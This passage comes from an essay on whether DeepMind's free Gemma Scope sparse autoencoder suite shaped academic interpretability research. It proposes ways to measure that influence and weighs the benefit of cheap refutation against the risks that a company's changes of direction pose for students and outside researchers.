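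Suppose SAE studies of Gemma 3 rise from 4 to 12 between two periods of equal length, while other studies of its internals rise from 20 to 30. SAE studies have tripled, but the model's general popularity accounts for a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of 2. Suppose the same calculation for the comparison model gives 1.25, because SAEs became more popular everywhere. Dividing 2 by 1.25 gives 1.6, so the suite increased SAE studies of Gemma 3 by 60%.

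This would test the claim about models. Testing the claim about the method would also require checking whether the number of SAE studies of other models fell at the same time. If it fell by as much as the number of Gemma studies rose, the suite only moved researchers from other models to Gemma. Qwen-Scope, released in 2026, would allow a second test with a different company and date.

The first suite allows a smaller test because it has SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 9B but for only three layers of the 27B model. Linear probes don't need a suite, so probing studies show which models researchers prefer for other reasons. If probing studies used the 9B model twice as often as the 27B model, and SAE studies used it ten times as often, the free SAEs would be a likely reason for the difference, though not the only one, since working with SAEs on a larger model also takes more compute.

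Lamsiyah and colleagues' register would be a useful start for either test, but they searched for studies of SAEs, so it mostly leaves out people who chose other methods. The comparison has to include those people.

To test the claim about conclusions, someone could remove the authors' names from a set of papers and ask experts how well the results support the conclusions. If papers with DeepMind mentors were more favourable to SAEs than their results justified before March 2025, and less favourable than justified afterwards, that would be evidence of steering. But the experts might recognise many of the papers, and there may be too few papers for a clear answer.

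### The wider influence of companies

AI research already depended heavily on companies when Gemma Scope was released, as Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson documented in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023). About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

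Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2024 that academics were short of computing power, and this shortage adds to this dependence. Those affected often have to choose between working with what a company releases and studying something much smaller.

These figures cover AI in general, and they don't show that companies changed academics' conclusions. But they help explain why one free suite could matter so much. They also suggest other explanations for what looks like the suite's influence. For example, if most students expect to work for a company, they may choose subjects that companies care about, with or without free tools.

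### Cheap refutation and sudden changes of course

The strongest argument for the release is that it made it easier for others to prove DeepMind wrong. Kantamneni, Wu, Farrell and their colleagues could all test SAEs without first training a suite. Without Gemma Scope, most of the evidence about SAEs on capable models would have come from companies that had invested in them and kept their models private. The release also suggests that DeepMind wasn't only interested in favourable results.

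But outsiders can only use a released tool to find the faults it allows them to test for. All the SAEs in the first suite shared a random seed, so Paulo and Belrose had to train their own to test whether the same latents recur across seeds. The release did not reduce the compute needed for this basic test.

The other worry is that a company can change its plans much faster than the people who rely on it can. When DeepMind deprioritised SAE research in March 2025, a doctoral student who had started on SAEs the previous September would have been about six months into a project that usually takes at least four years. DeepMind's researchers could move to new work within weeks and keep the same salaries and colleagues, but the student might have had to find a new research question and perhaps a new supervisor.

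How much the student loses depends on the project. A student who wanted to apply SAEs to a problem in linguistics could continue with the first suite or use the better one that DeepMind later released. Nobody can withdraw the first suite, because its licence lets anyone copy and share it. Someone who had planned to design better SAEs was in a worse position, because one of the main groups interested in such designs had said they were no longer a priority for it. People on short programmes such as MATS risked the least, since they could choose a different subject after a few months.

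DeepMind also helped outside researchers by publishing the experiment, its reasons for changing direction and its doubts, so they could judge for themselves whether to follow. Many companies change direction without explaining why. Had DeepMind done the same, outsiders might have spent years repeating work it already knew was unpromising.

Free tools for one method may lead outside researchers to neglect others. This is less of a problem for linear probes, prompts and differences of means, the methods that beat SAEs, because they cost almost nothing to use. The greater concern is methods that universities can't afford and no company supports. If one of these were better than SAEs, outsiders might not find out for a long time, and the lack of outside research could look like evidence that it wasn't worth studying.

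That risk may be shrinking, because the methods of Liu and Han and of Vafaii and colleagues need far less training data than Gemma Scope did. If they hold up in further tests, academics will depend less on what a company decides to train, although they will still need a company to provide a capable model to study.
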